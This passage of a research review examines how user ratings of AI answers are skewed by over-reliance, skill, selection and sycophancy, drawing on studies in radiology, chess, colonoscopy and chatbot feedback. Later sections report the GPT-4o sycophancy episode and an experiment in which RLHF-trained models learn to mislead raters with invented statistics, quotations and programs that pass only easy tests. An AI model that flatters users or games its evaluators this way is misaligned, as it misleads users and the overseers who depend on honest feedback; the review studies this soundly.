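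Their result does not rule out a link between ability and over-reliance, because the benefit of AI is the gains from right advice minus the losses from wrong advice. The average benefit was close to zero. Weaker radiologists could have gained more from the AI's right predictions and lost more from its wrong ones, leaving them with about the same benefit as everyone else.

### Experience, skill and the AI people are given

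Differences in actual skill may explain why experience protected people in some experiments and not in others. The very experienced radiologists in the aneurysm study found 94% of aneurysms without help, compared with 69% for beginners, and false alarms hardly affected them. The Barrett's experts were only slightly more accurate than the non-experts before they saw the AI's output, and the trained tutors were no more accurate than lay people. Neither the Barrett's experts nor the tutors were better at telling right advice from wrong. This is a conjecture based on a few small studies, but if it is right, choosing raters by their credentials is a poor way to find people who catch errors.

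A more experienced professional can benefit more from AI than a less experienced one. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a radiologist with 26 years of experience improved significantly with AI, while one with 15 years did not, apparently because the second was already better without it.

Reviews of the research on medical imaging have the same difficulty. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found several studies in which less experienced readers benefited more from AI, but many of the experience groups contained only one person. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance* found some studies with this pattern and others with the opposite. Counting images instead of people can make such studies look larger than they are. The aneurysm study included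 360 readings, but its beginners were three residents, and one unusually trusting resident could have produced much of the difference.

Several of these experiments were also artificial, because researchers planted the errors and made them more common than they would be in a well-tested product. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The evidence of benefit is stronger. In a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, for example, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. AI can bring such a benefit even if doctors rely too much on particular wrong suggestions, as long as the AI is right often enough.

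In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers also decided when people would see the AI's advice. Kim and colleagues even told participants to look at the AI's marks before the original scan. A radiologist who would normally leave the software off therefore contributed as many verdicts as one who would consult it for every patient, so such experiments cannot show whether the professionals who miss the most errors also use AI the most.

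## Who uses AI when use is voluntary

Lichess, a free online chess site, offers analysis of any finished game by Stockfish, an AI far stronger than any human player. Stockfish grades every move and shows which move would have been best. Players can use the analysis as much as they like or ignore it. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, used more than five years of records from the site to study who seeks this help and whether they learn from it.

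The site shows whether someone has analysed a game but not who did. Riedl and Bogert therefore looked only at games between a person and a chess program, where the person is almost certainly the one who requested the analysis. They kept each player's first 50 such games, a total of 403,010 games by 52,251 players. Players analysed 15% of the games. Only 29% of players analysed any of their games, and the most any player analysed was 49 of 50.

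Players were more likely to analyse a win (a 21% chance) than a loss (11%). Stronger players were more likely to analyse their losses. For a player rated one standard deviation higher (about 300 points), the odds of analysing a loss were about 23% higher, which would turn an 11% chance into about 13%. The odds of analysing a win hardly differed with rating.

More skilled players used the AI only slightly more. Across all games, the correlation between a player's rating and using the analysis was 0.04. The estimates for wins and losses exclude players who never analysed a game, so they are better evidence about which games users review than about who becomes a user.

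### Why the gains from AI analysis disappeared

Overall, players who had analysed more games with the AI did not play more accurately afterwards. Analysing losses did seem to help. Accuracy in later games averaged 88 out of 100, and it tended to be 0.05 points higher for each loss a player had analysed and 0.05 points lower for each win. But players who choose to study their losses are probably keen to improve, and they might have improved without the AI.

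Riedl and Bogert tried to remove this selection effect by first predicting each player's use of the analysis from circumstances that should affect use without directly affecting chess skill. These included whether the player had discovered the feature yet and how many games other people analysed that day, which falls when the feature is not working. The gap between a player's predicted and actual use was a rough measure of everything else that drives use, including motivation. They then added this measure to their model of how accurately people play. If keen players both review more and improve more, this should account for their keenness and leave only the effect of the AI. With this correction, analysing games had no effect on later accuracy, whether the player had won or lost them.

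The correction works only if the circumstances used to predict AI use are unrelated to players' motivation. Keen players probably discover the analysis feature sooner, in which case the prediction partly reflects their motivation. Riedl and Bogert did not measure motivation directly, though they argue that it is the most plausible explanation. Their result is still a good reason to distrust simple comparisons between heavy and light users of AI.

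The analysis may also have made players more alike. The site released 42 major updates during part of the period, and 24 concerned the analysis feature. In the 15 days after those updates, the variety of opening moves across the site fell by 0.14 standard deviations (p = 0.043), while it rose after the other 18. Players may simply have been converging on better openings. But if chatbot users also pick up views from the chatbot they consult, more of their mistakes will match the chatbot's, and they will approve wrong answers even when they aren't deferring to it.

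### People who find AI magical

Surveys of willingness to use AI show the opposite pattern from the chess records. Across seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who know less about AI are usually more willing to use it. Few people expect this, and all 36 executives the researchers asked at a European insurance company would have aimed new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

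In the first study, "AI literacy" was a country's score on an index of AI jobs, skills and courses. In the others, it was a person's score on a test of 17 or 25 questions about how AI works, where companies use it and what rules apply to it. The table converts the results of the first six studies into correlations.

| Who took part | Measure of willingness to use AI | Correlation with AI literacy |
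|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Share of people with favourable views of AI products | −0.60 |
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for writing assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 people online | Reported use of AI tools in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 people online | Interest in AI products in general | −0.07 |
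| 1,099 people online | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −0.19 |

Tully and colleagues propose that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it because it seems magical to them. People with lower AI literacy scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and reported more awe. They also thought AI was less capable and feared it more, so a high opinion of its abilities does not explain their willingness. In the sample of US adults, the sense of magic accounted for between 10% and 30% of the link between lower literacy and willingness to use AI.

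The seventh study tested this idea by varying the tasks. Some of its 1,006 participants considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet. The rest considered similar tasks that do not, such as checking a news outlet's facts and sources. People with lower AI literacy were more willing than people with higher literacy to leave AI the tasks that seem to need human qualities, and less willing to leave it the others.

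Careless answers could have produced part of the link between low AI literacy and heavier use. In the study of past use, people averaged about 1.8 on a five-point scale. Someone who clicked at random would average 3 and fail the literacy test, and so would look like a heavy user with low AI literacy. The researchers used attention checks, which probably removed some of these people but not all.

AI literacy is also different from the ability to do a task. A tax adviser who knows nothing about language models may spot a wrong answer about tax that a programmer who understands them well would miss. The study of past use came closer to measuring ability, because it included 20 questions on history, biology, geography and literature. Scores on these questions correlated at 0.51 with AI literacy and at −0.24 with use of AI, so people with less general knowledge tended to report using AI more.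 This fits the worry about feedback, but the tools included meditation apps and website builders as well as chatbots.

### Asking for a review or for an answer

Both findings can be true because the chess players and the survey participants were choosing different kinds of help. Lichess analysis appears after the game, so the AI can only point out what went wrong, which appeals mainly to people who want to get better. Most of the survey questions were about having AI do a task, which is more useful to people who would struggle to do it themselves. The Lichess analysis also differs from the help in the tournament chess experiment, where players could adopt an adviser's answers.

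When AI supplies part of the answer, less able people seem to ask for it more. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, gave people puzzles that required working out the order of six objects from a set of clues. Participants could ask an AI for help once per puzzle, but asking reduced their score on a solved puzzle by a fifth of a point. For one group of 43 people, the AI revealed the positions of three objects. Those who had done worse on earlier puzzles without AI asked for help on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for those who had done better. The weaker performers also spent less time thinking before they asked.

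A negative link of this kind between ability and use would make feedback less reliable, because weaker users would give more of it, though the effect on a dataset could be modest. If both halves of the group tried equally many puzzles, the weaker half would make about 63% of the requests. The AI in the experiment was never wrong, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people catch wrong answers. As an invented example, suppose the weaker half would catch 40% of them and the stronger half 60%. The catch rate per answer would then be 47.5%, compared with 50% for the average person.

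The same person may also seek both kinds of help. In a survey at a selective American college, Contractor and Reyes (2025) found in *Generative AI in Higher Education* that student users often worked with AI and also often had it do the work for them. A student might ask a chatbot to criticise one essay and to write the next. A developer who only counts messages could not tell these uses apart, although the student has a draft to compare with the chatbot's reply only when asking for criticism.

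### Education, seniority and checking

Riedl and Bogert cite a United Nations report which found that people with more education and higher incomes are more likely to adopt AI. They also cite a Danish-based research project on ChatGPT which found that women are less likely to adopt it. At the college that Contractor and Reyes surveyed, more than 80% of students used AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, and use differed most between fields of study. These data do not suggest that AI mainly attracts less able people, but education and income are poor measures of ability at a particular task, and adopting a tool is different from using it heavily.

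Some people choose AI for tasks where they can catch its errors. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior software developers, who decided whether to use AI mainly by whether they could check the result. Deadlines and task difficulty mattered less. They tended to use AI for simple data operations, for example. If most users behaved like this, heavy users would catch a large share of AI errors, because they would ask most often about what they know best. But this evidence is self-reported, and because all the developers were junior, it cannot show whether checking increases with seniority.

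People can also want to check AI output without being able to check it well. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying AI output, but they reported less progress in judging whether it was accurate. One student accepted a wrong answer about an unfamiliar point of tax law and concluded that judging AI output requires understanding the field. This student would count as a careful user in a survey that measured only whether people check.

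### Whether AI use erodes skill

If heavy users turn out to be less able, it may be because less able people use AI more or because using AI makes people less able. Both have the same effect on today's ratings, since the covariance formula depends only on how use and catch rates vary together. But if use erodes skill, the same users will catch fewer errors each year, and excluding weak users at the start will not prevent this.

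The best-known evidence of such skill loss, often called deskilling, comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The system switched on or off automatically by date, so weaker doctors could not have chosen to use it more.

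The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 procedures each. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

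This rules out self-selection as the main explanation, but something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients.

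Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before the AI arrived, although randomised trials had led people to expect an increase of about 8 points. A loss of unaided skill explains only part of this pattern, whereas a change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% may also be due to chance.

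*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
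| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last period were 0.93 times those in the first, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is consistent with a moderate loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, although the two studies counted different growths. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because these doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last period, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

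Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish doctors may have become less watchful because they were used to having the AI, and might have recovered if it had been taken away. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline, and that doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result reassuring, but doctors could have improved over three years for other reasons. In his review, Sánchez found direct evidence that AI had eroded clinicians' skills only in the Polish study.

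### AI use and later skill in a controlled experiment

In their puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues measured skill before and after AI use. Participants first solved puzzles for at least 8 minutes without AI, then for 20 minutes under one of three randomly assigned conditions, and then for another 8 minutes without AI. In the 20-minute phase, 42 people had no AI, 47 could ask an AI that revealed the position of one object, and 43 could ask one that revealed the positions of three.

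People who had asked AI for help on more than 40% of puzzles did worse in the final phase than people with similar early scores who had not used AI. They placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99, and took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 78. Light users did about as well as non-users with similar early scores.

People chose how much to use the AI, so the result doesn't show that heavy use harmed learning. Wu and colleagues matched participants only on their speed and accuracy in the first phase. Someone who was getting tired or bored might have asked for more help and also done badly later, even if the AI had no effect. There were also only 24 heavy users.

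Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and shows much less harm. People with access to the more helpful AI did about as well in the final phase as people without any AI. Those with the less helpful AI did somewhat worse, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Most participants improved during the hour, so even the worst results suggest slower learning rather than a loss of existing skills.

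AI could still have harmed some people even if it did no harm on average. Wu and colleagues scored the final phase by the number of objects placed correctly per minute. Without AI, the initially stronger half scored 4.82 and the weaker half 3.36. After access to the more helpful AI, the stronger half scored 5.19 and the weaker half 2.63. The AI may therefore have widened the gap by helping the stronger half a little and holding back the weaker half. But each of these groups had only about 20 people, and the researchers tested for a gap within each condition, not for a difference between the two gaps.

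Among participants who had this AI, the weaker ones were also slightly more convinced than the stronger ones that they had found a strategy for the puzzles. If the pattern is real, selection and skill loss would reinforce each other, because the people who ask the AI for help most would learn the least and would not notice.

### How to tell selection from skill loss

An experiment can measure selection and skill loss separately if it randomises access to AI but lets people decide how much to use it. Researchers would first test everyone without AI, then give a random half access for several months, and then test everyone again without it. Among those with access, comparing first scores with later use would show who chooses AI. Comparing the two halves' final scores would show how access affects skill. A change in patients or workload over those months would affect both halves equally, so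 it could not explain a difference between them. Wu and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, but it lasted only about an hour and used an AI that was always right.

This design measures the effect of having access, which may be small if many people hardly use the AI. To find the effect of heavy use, researchers could also randomly vary the price of asking. Suppose people who can ask for free use the AI on 60% of questions, and people who pay a small fee use it on 20%. If the first group later scores 70% without AI and the second scores 74%, then using the AI on 40 percentage points more of the questions lowered scores by 4 points, or 1 point for every 10. This assumes that the fee affects later skill only by changing how much people use the AI.

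Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a period with AI and a period without, in random order. Such trials need fewer doctors because each one serves as their own comparison. But they work poorly if skill loss persists, because doctors who start with AI would carry the loss into their period without it. A long gap between the periods would reduce this problem, and repeated tests during the gap would show whether the doctors recover.

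In studies of feedback, the final test should also include AI answers that are sometimes wrong. People could become less inclined to check AI answers even if they keep their unaided skill, or become warier even if they lose some of it. A test without AI would not detect either change.

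## What ratings from deployed assistants record

Heavy use of an AI affects feedback only if the user gives a verdict that the developer can record. The main public evidence on such verdicts comes from Sharma and colleagues, who used language models to classify Claude conversations without reading them. They measured how common certain harmful patterns were in a sample of about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. To learn how users felt about these patterns, they used a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025.

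The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, the assistant might distort beliefs by agreeing that neighbours and the police are plotting against the user. Value judgements could be distorted if the user lets the assistant decide whether a partner is a bad person, and actions if the user sends a breakup message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

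Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations that were plainly technical, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on each measure. Opus rated the risk of distorted beliefs severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks to value judgements and actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

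These rates are rough. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can still confuse a moderate case with a severe one. Severe cases are also so rare that a few false alarms could greatly inflate their rate. If the model wrongly graded one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of the conversations counted as severe cases of distorted beliefs. The screening step lowered the rates somewhat, because it discarded slightly more than 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem.

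None of the three measures is the same as over-reliance. Distorted beliefs come closest because they concern facts, but the assistant usually distorted them by validating what the user already thought, and rarely by inventing something. An assistant that confirms a user's conspiracy theory is being sycophantic, but the user has not given up their own judgement. People do hand over their judgement in the other two cases, but those questions often have no right answer to check the advice against.

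### Thumbs up for risky conversations

Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of all rated interactions. The share was higher among interactions with a moderate or severe risk, for all three measures and across all topics.

Timing may explain part of the difference, because the comparison pools all months. The share of ratings that were thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and risky conversations also became more common, especially after May 2025. If all the risky conversations had taken place from June 2025 onwards, about 83% of them would have received a thumbs-up even if users had rated them just like any others. Timing could therefore account for a gap of up to about three percentage points.

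The ratings also cannot show what users would have thought of a more careful answer, since users saw only one answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Its choices were about as likely to be disempowering as replies picked at random. So although users' approval was higher for risky conversations, this model had no strong preference for or against disempowering replies.

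One artificial user has a report due at five o'clock, has not eaten, and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Two of the replies recommend eating before returning to the report. The preference model scored the reply that gave plain orders 0.84 and the one that left the decision to the user −0.14. The researchers' grader counted the reply with plain orders as disempowering, but a tired person might reasonably want it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". In that case, a thumbs-up accurately records what the user wanted and misleads the developer only if the user would later regret deferring.

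### Ratings after users act on advice

Some conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations had signs that a user had adopted a false belief because of the assistant, and 0.018% had signs that a user had acted against their own values. The researchers found no signs of actual harm involving value judgements in that sample, but found some in the rated data.

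The share of thumbs up was higher than the baseline when users had apparently adopted a false belief, and substantially lower when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements. This fits the idea that people notice bad consequences more easily than false beliefs. For example, a user who loses a friend over a message gets a kind of feedback that a user who adopts a conspiracy theory does not.

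However, the way the researchers identified these cases would by itself produce much of this pattern. The signs of a distorted action often included regret, such as "I regretted it instantly", and few people who write that will press thumbs-up. The signs of a false belief included remarks that praise the assistant, such as "you've opened my eyes". The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how often people who act on bad advice come to disapprove of it. Someone who regrets sending a message a week later may never reopen the conversation, and any thumbs-up they gave at the time will stay in the data.

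The rise in risky conversations among the rated ones may reflect a change in who gives feedback. Conversations about software made up a shrinking share of the rated data, but risk also rose within the most affected topics, so the change in topics cannot fully explain the rise. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, fewer users may encounter basic failures to complain about, which would leave personal conversations overrepresented. The same people may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

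The researchers also checked whether a topic attracted more rated conversations in months when it was riskier. For mental health the correlation was 0.92, which would fit with users liking the riskier conversations. For software development it was −0.92. These figures are weak evidence about what users prefer, because with only about 14 months of data, any two quantities that drift steadily will correlate strongly.

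### How user approval misled OpenAI

According to OpenAI, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update incorporated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made better use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI's tests before the release were unlikely to catch the problem. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test with a small group of users, which it judged by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. But OpenAI had partly trained the model to earn thumbs up, so a good thumbs-up score was not independent evidence of quality. The expert testers were more independent, but they did not identify sycophancy. Some of them worried about the model's tone and style, and their impressions were the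 only evidence OpenAI had against the favourable numbers.

Two days after the release, the company could tell from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. User feedback, which had helped cause the problem, also helped the company notice it.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would not help with errors that users never discover, such as the tenant's wrong notice period.

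In a longer statement that followed, OpenAI announced changes that depend less on user satisfaction. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over problems such as hallucination or deception even if the A/B test looked good. It also planned a trial phase for users who opt in, though these volunteers would be another self-selected group and probably keener on AI than most. Neither statement includes a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from that data.

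### Who gives a rating

Most answers never get a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), in 2% of their conversations. This is compatible with the survey in which three quarters of ChatGPT users said they had given feedback, because that figure includes people who gave it only a few times.

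The developers expressed opinions much more often in their messages. A language model labeled the tone of about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive, and people who checked a sample agreed with its labels 75% of the time. Users can often get a better answer by complaining but gain nothing by praising. Thumbs ratings seem to be more positive, at least for Claude, where about four in five were positive. These figures come from different products and users, but an assistant's developer who looked only at the thumbs could easily get a more favorable picture than one who read the messages.

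Ratings also come disproportionately from people with strong feelings. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) warn that a simple average of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be 40 to 50 percentage points away from a system's true quality. In their simulations, it was off by 25 to 43 points. A statistical correction reduced the error to 4 to 13 points, but it needed good prior information about how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to leave a rating. With only vague assumptions, the error remained 22 to 33 points.

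A developer could get that information by asking a random sample of users for a rating. But this kind of correction only estimates the ratings all users would have given, including any errors they share.

Thumbs down may be somewhat more trustworthy than thumbs up. In the data from *BlenderBot 3*, paid crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes of the smaller model and 70% of their likes. Only about 37% of users who disliked a reply from the larger model chose "nonsensical or incorrect" as the reason, and a similar share complained that the bot had gone off topic or ignored them. A count of dislikes is therefore a poor measure of how many factual errors people catch. The bot also dates from 2022, and a current assistant's mistakes are usually much less obvious.

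### Whether people who notice errors report them

Noticing an error improves a user's feedback only if the user reports it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people, who each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each task came with written requirements, and in two of the three tasks, one paragraph of the assistant's answer broke a requirement, for instance by proposing an installation in two weeks when the limit was one. Participants could accept the answer, or select paragraphs and write what changes they would ask for.

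At the end, the researchers revealed the errors and asked participants whether they had noticed them. The table compares their answers with what they had done earlier.

| What the person said afterwards | Accepted the faulty paragraph | Described the error in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the error | 24% | 72% |
| Suspected a problem | 90% | 4% or less |
| Noticed nothing | 92% | 4% or less |

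Most people who noticed an error reported it. Those with only a vague suspicion behaved almost exactly like those who had noticed nothing, so a developer would not have learned of their doubts.

The 72% figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because the researchers asked everyone for a verdict and people using a real assistant aren't asked for one. On the other hand, some people may have claimed to have noticed an error that they only learned about from the researchers' explanation, which would make reporting look rarer than it was.

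Half of the participants first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences. They were more satisfied with the assistant than the other participants were, but spent an average of 55 seconds reading each answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% for the others, and 76% of the correct ones, compared with 61%. The questions therefore made people more willing to accept answers, but no worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones. Discrimination ($d'$) was about 0.66 with the questions and 0.56 without them, while response bias ($c$) was about −0.38 with the questions and 0 without them.

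Some of this leniency was reasonable, since the answers did fit the preferences people had just given. But people also accepted flawed answers more often when the error concerned a part of the decision they had been asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). Being asked about installing a lock may have led them to assume that the assistant had got the installation right. A developer who chose between the two designs based on user satisfaction would pick the one with more false approvals.

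In real conversations, it is harder to tell whether a user who raises no objection has checked the answer. The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) looked for signs of checking in 9,830 Claude conversations with several exchanges. When Claude had produced an output such as a document or program, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. They may have trusted the output because it looked finished. But they may also have run the program or shown the document to a colleague, which would not appear in the chat.

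Other users stop using the assistant. Among the Google developers, those whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four (a correlation of 0.15). The sample excluded anyone who had made ten or fewer requests, so it missed people who gave up after one or two bad answers. Nam and colleagues measured how developers felt about the answers, not whether the answers were right, so the logs can't be used to tell whether the people who left were the ones who catch the most errors. They point out that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer or satisfied with a subtly wrong one.

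### Errors that users see and models miss

One response to these problems would be to replace user feedback with AI systems' judgments of the answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, show what this would lose. They collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, for example by correcting it or asking again. Two models revised each answer, once with the user's objection and once without it.

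The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the user's objection and 89% with it. For the smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%. The larger model could thus find most of the problems by itself, but users still pointed out many it would have missed.

AI judges often missed the improvement. The researchers took the cases in which only the revision made with the objection had fixed the problem, and showed both revisions, but not the objection, to a strong model. The judge, which could also declare a tie, preferred the corrected answer in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. A developer who relied on this judge would have concluded that the objections were of little use.

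In another test, the researchers deliberately damaged answers so that they knew what was wrong. In one example, they removed a condition from a database command, which made it delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. When a model could repair the damage without a hint, it picked the better of two repairs by another model 88% of the time, compared with 72% when it needed the hint. Models are therefore weakest as judges on the errors they cannot find by themselves, where a human verdict would be most valuable.

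The evidence from real conversations is limited because "fixing the problem" there meant doing what the user's objection called for, and the user may have been wrong. The automated check of these fixes also agreed only weakly with a human's judgement, although agreement was high for the deliberately damaged answers. Many objections were also matters of taste. A model judged that only 47.9% of the objections would apply to everyone who asked the same question. For instance, a complaint that a pasta recipe should have been vegan is useful for one cook but is no reason to change the recipe for others.

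Don-Yehiya and colleagues also excluded positive feedback, so their results support keeping users' objections, but not necessarily their thumbs up. A user who believes every answer can give any number of thumbs up, but will rarely write a specific correction, because that requires noticing an error. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, nearly all the written descriptions of an error came from people who said they had noticed it. Written objections still leave out every error that nobody saw. A developer who treated the absence of an objection as approval would also be counting deferential users' uncritical acceptance again.

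### Linking ability, deference and ratings

No published study so far has measured ability, deference and voluntary ratings in the same people. Shaw and Nave measured the first two in their puzzle experiments but collected no ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the ratings of frequent and infrequent users but did not set up their chatbot to give false answers. Zheng and colleagues recorded who noticed errors and who accepted them but did not test how well people could do the tasks alone.

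Such a study is difficult because users rarely rate answers. Suppose users rate 0.6% of turns, as the Google developers did, and 5% of the answers are wrong. If they rate right and wrong answers equally often, researchers would need about 3.3 million turns to collect 1,000 ratings of wrong answers. The Google logs would contain about ten such ratings. Asking people to rate more often would solve this problem but also change who rates.

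Only developers have data on that scale, and they have begun to let others use it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic allowed three outside research institutions to design and run their own studies of Claude conversations through its privacy-preserving analysis tool. Such studies could compare rated conversations with unrated ones, but they could not measure the users' ability. To do that, researchers would have to recruit volunteers, test them without AI, and then watch them use an assistant that sometimes makes known mistakes and has optional thumbs buttons. Without such data, experiments on how feedback changes a model have had to rely on simulated users, whose blind spots the researchers choose.

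## Experiments that train models on fallible approval

In two experiments from 2024, researchers trained a model on approval that could be mistaken. In the first, hired people judged a model's answers before and after training. The second used simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful advice.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment with hired people. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could compare how often the model was right with how often people believed it.

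The training rewards came from reward models and programming tests, not from the hired raters. For reading, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

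Afterwards, 35 readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether the model had produced an answer or program before or after training.

Training raised approval by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in the two reading setups and by 14.3 points in programming, but it barely improved the accuracy of the answers. The table shows how the raters' judgements changed.

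| Source of the reward | Wrong answers approved | Mistaken verdicts overall | Raters who made more mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judges of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 71% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 90% |

In the first reading setup, raters did worse than chance after training. The false approval rates include only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase.

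### How the answers became more convincing

Before training, the reading model often produced poor arguments for its wrong answers, sometimes defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments kept to one answer and supported it with invented statistics, invented quotations or selected fragments of the passage. The reasoning still contained errors, but they were subtler.

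The programming model learned to pass the kinds of tests people write. One of its wrong programs passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was easy to find. The trained model's wrong programs also contained fewer of the common errors that raters look for first. They were more tangled too, which made raters depend more on their tests.

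The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead of simulated human approval, false approval rose much less. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused most of the increase.

### Careful raters and blind ones

These raters were probably better judges than a random group of chatbot users. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a mistaken one. The researchers hired 45 raters and dropped ten after a trial, mainly for low accuracy and particularly for agreeing blindly with the model. Training can therefore raise false approval even among people chosen for their ability to resist it.

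The results by rater show only how many raters made more mistakes, not whether the weaker or more deferential ones were affected most. If one rater judged each answer, each rater would have seen only about seven answers from each model in each setup, too few to measure individual differences. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study raters of varying ability.

The ten dropped readers would not have made the problem worse, because someone who approves everything already has a false approval rate of 100%, which training cannot raise. Their ratings also can't train the model to favor one answer over another, since every answer gets a thumbs-up. Ratings teach a model to mislead when people approve some answers and reject others for reasons unrelated to truth, such as whether an answer contains a statistic. In the earlier bluffing example, heavy users did damage by approving bluffs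 more often than honest replies, not by approving a lot in general.

### A failed replication

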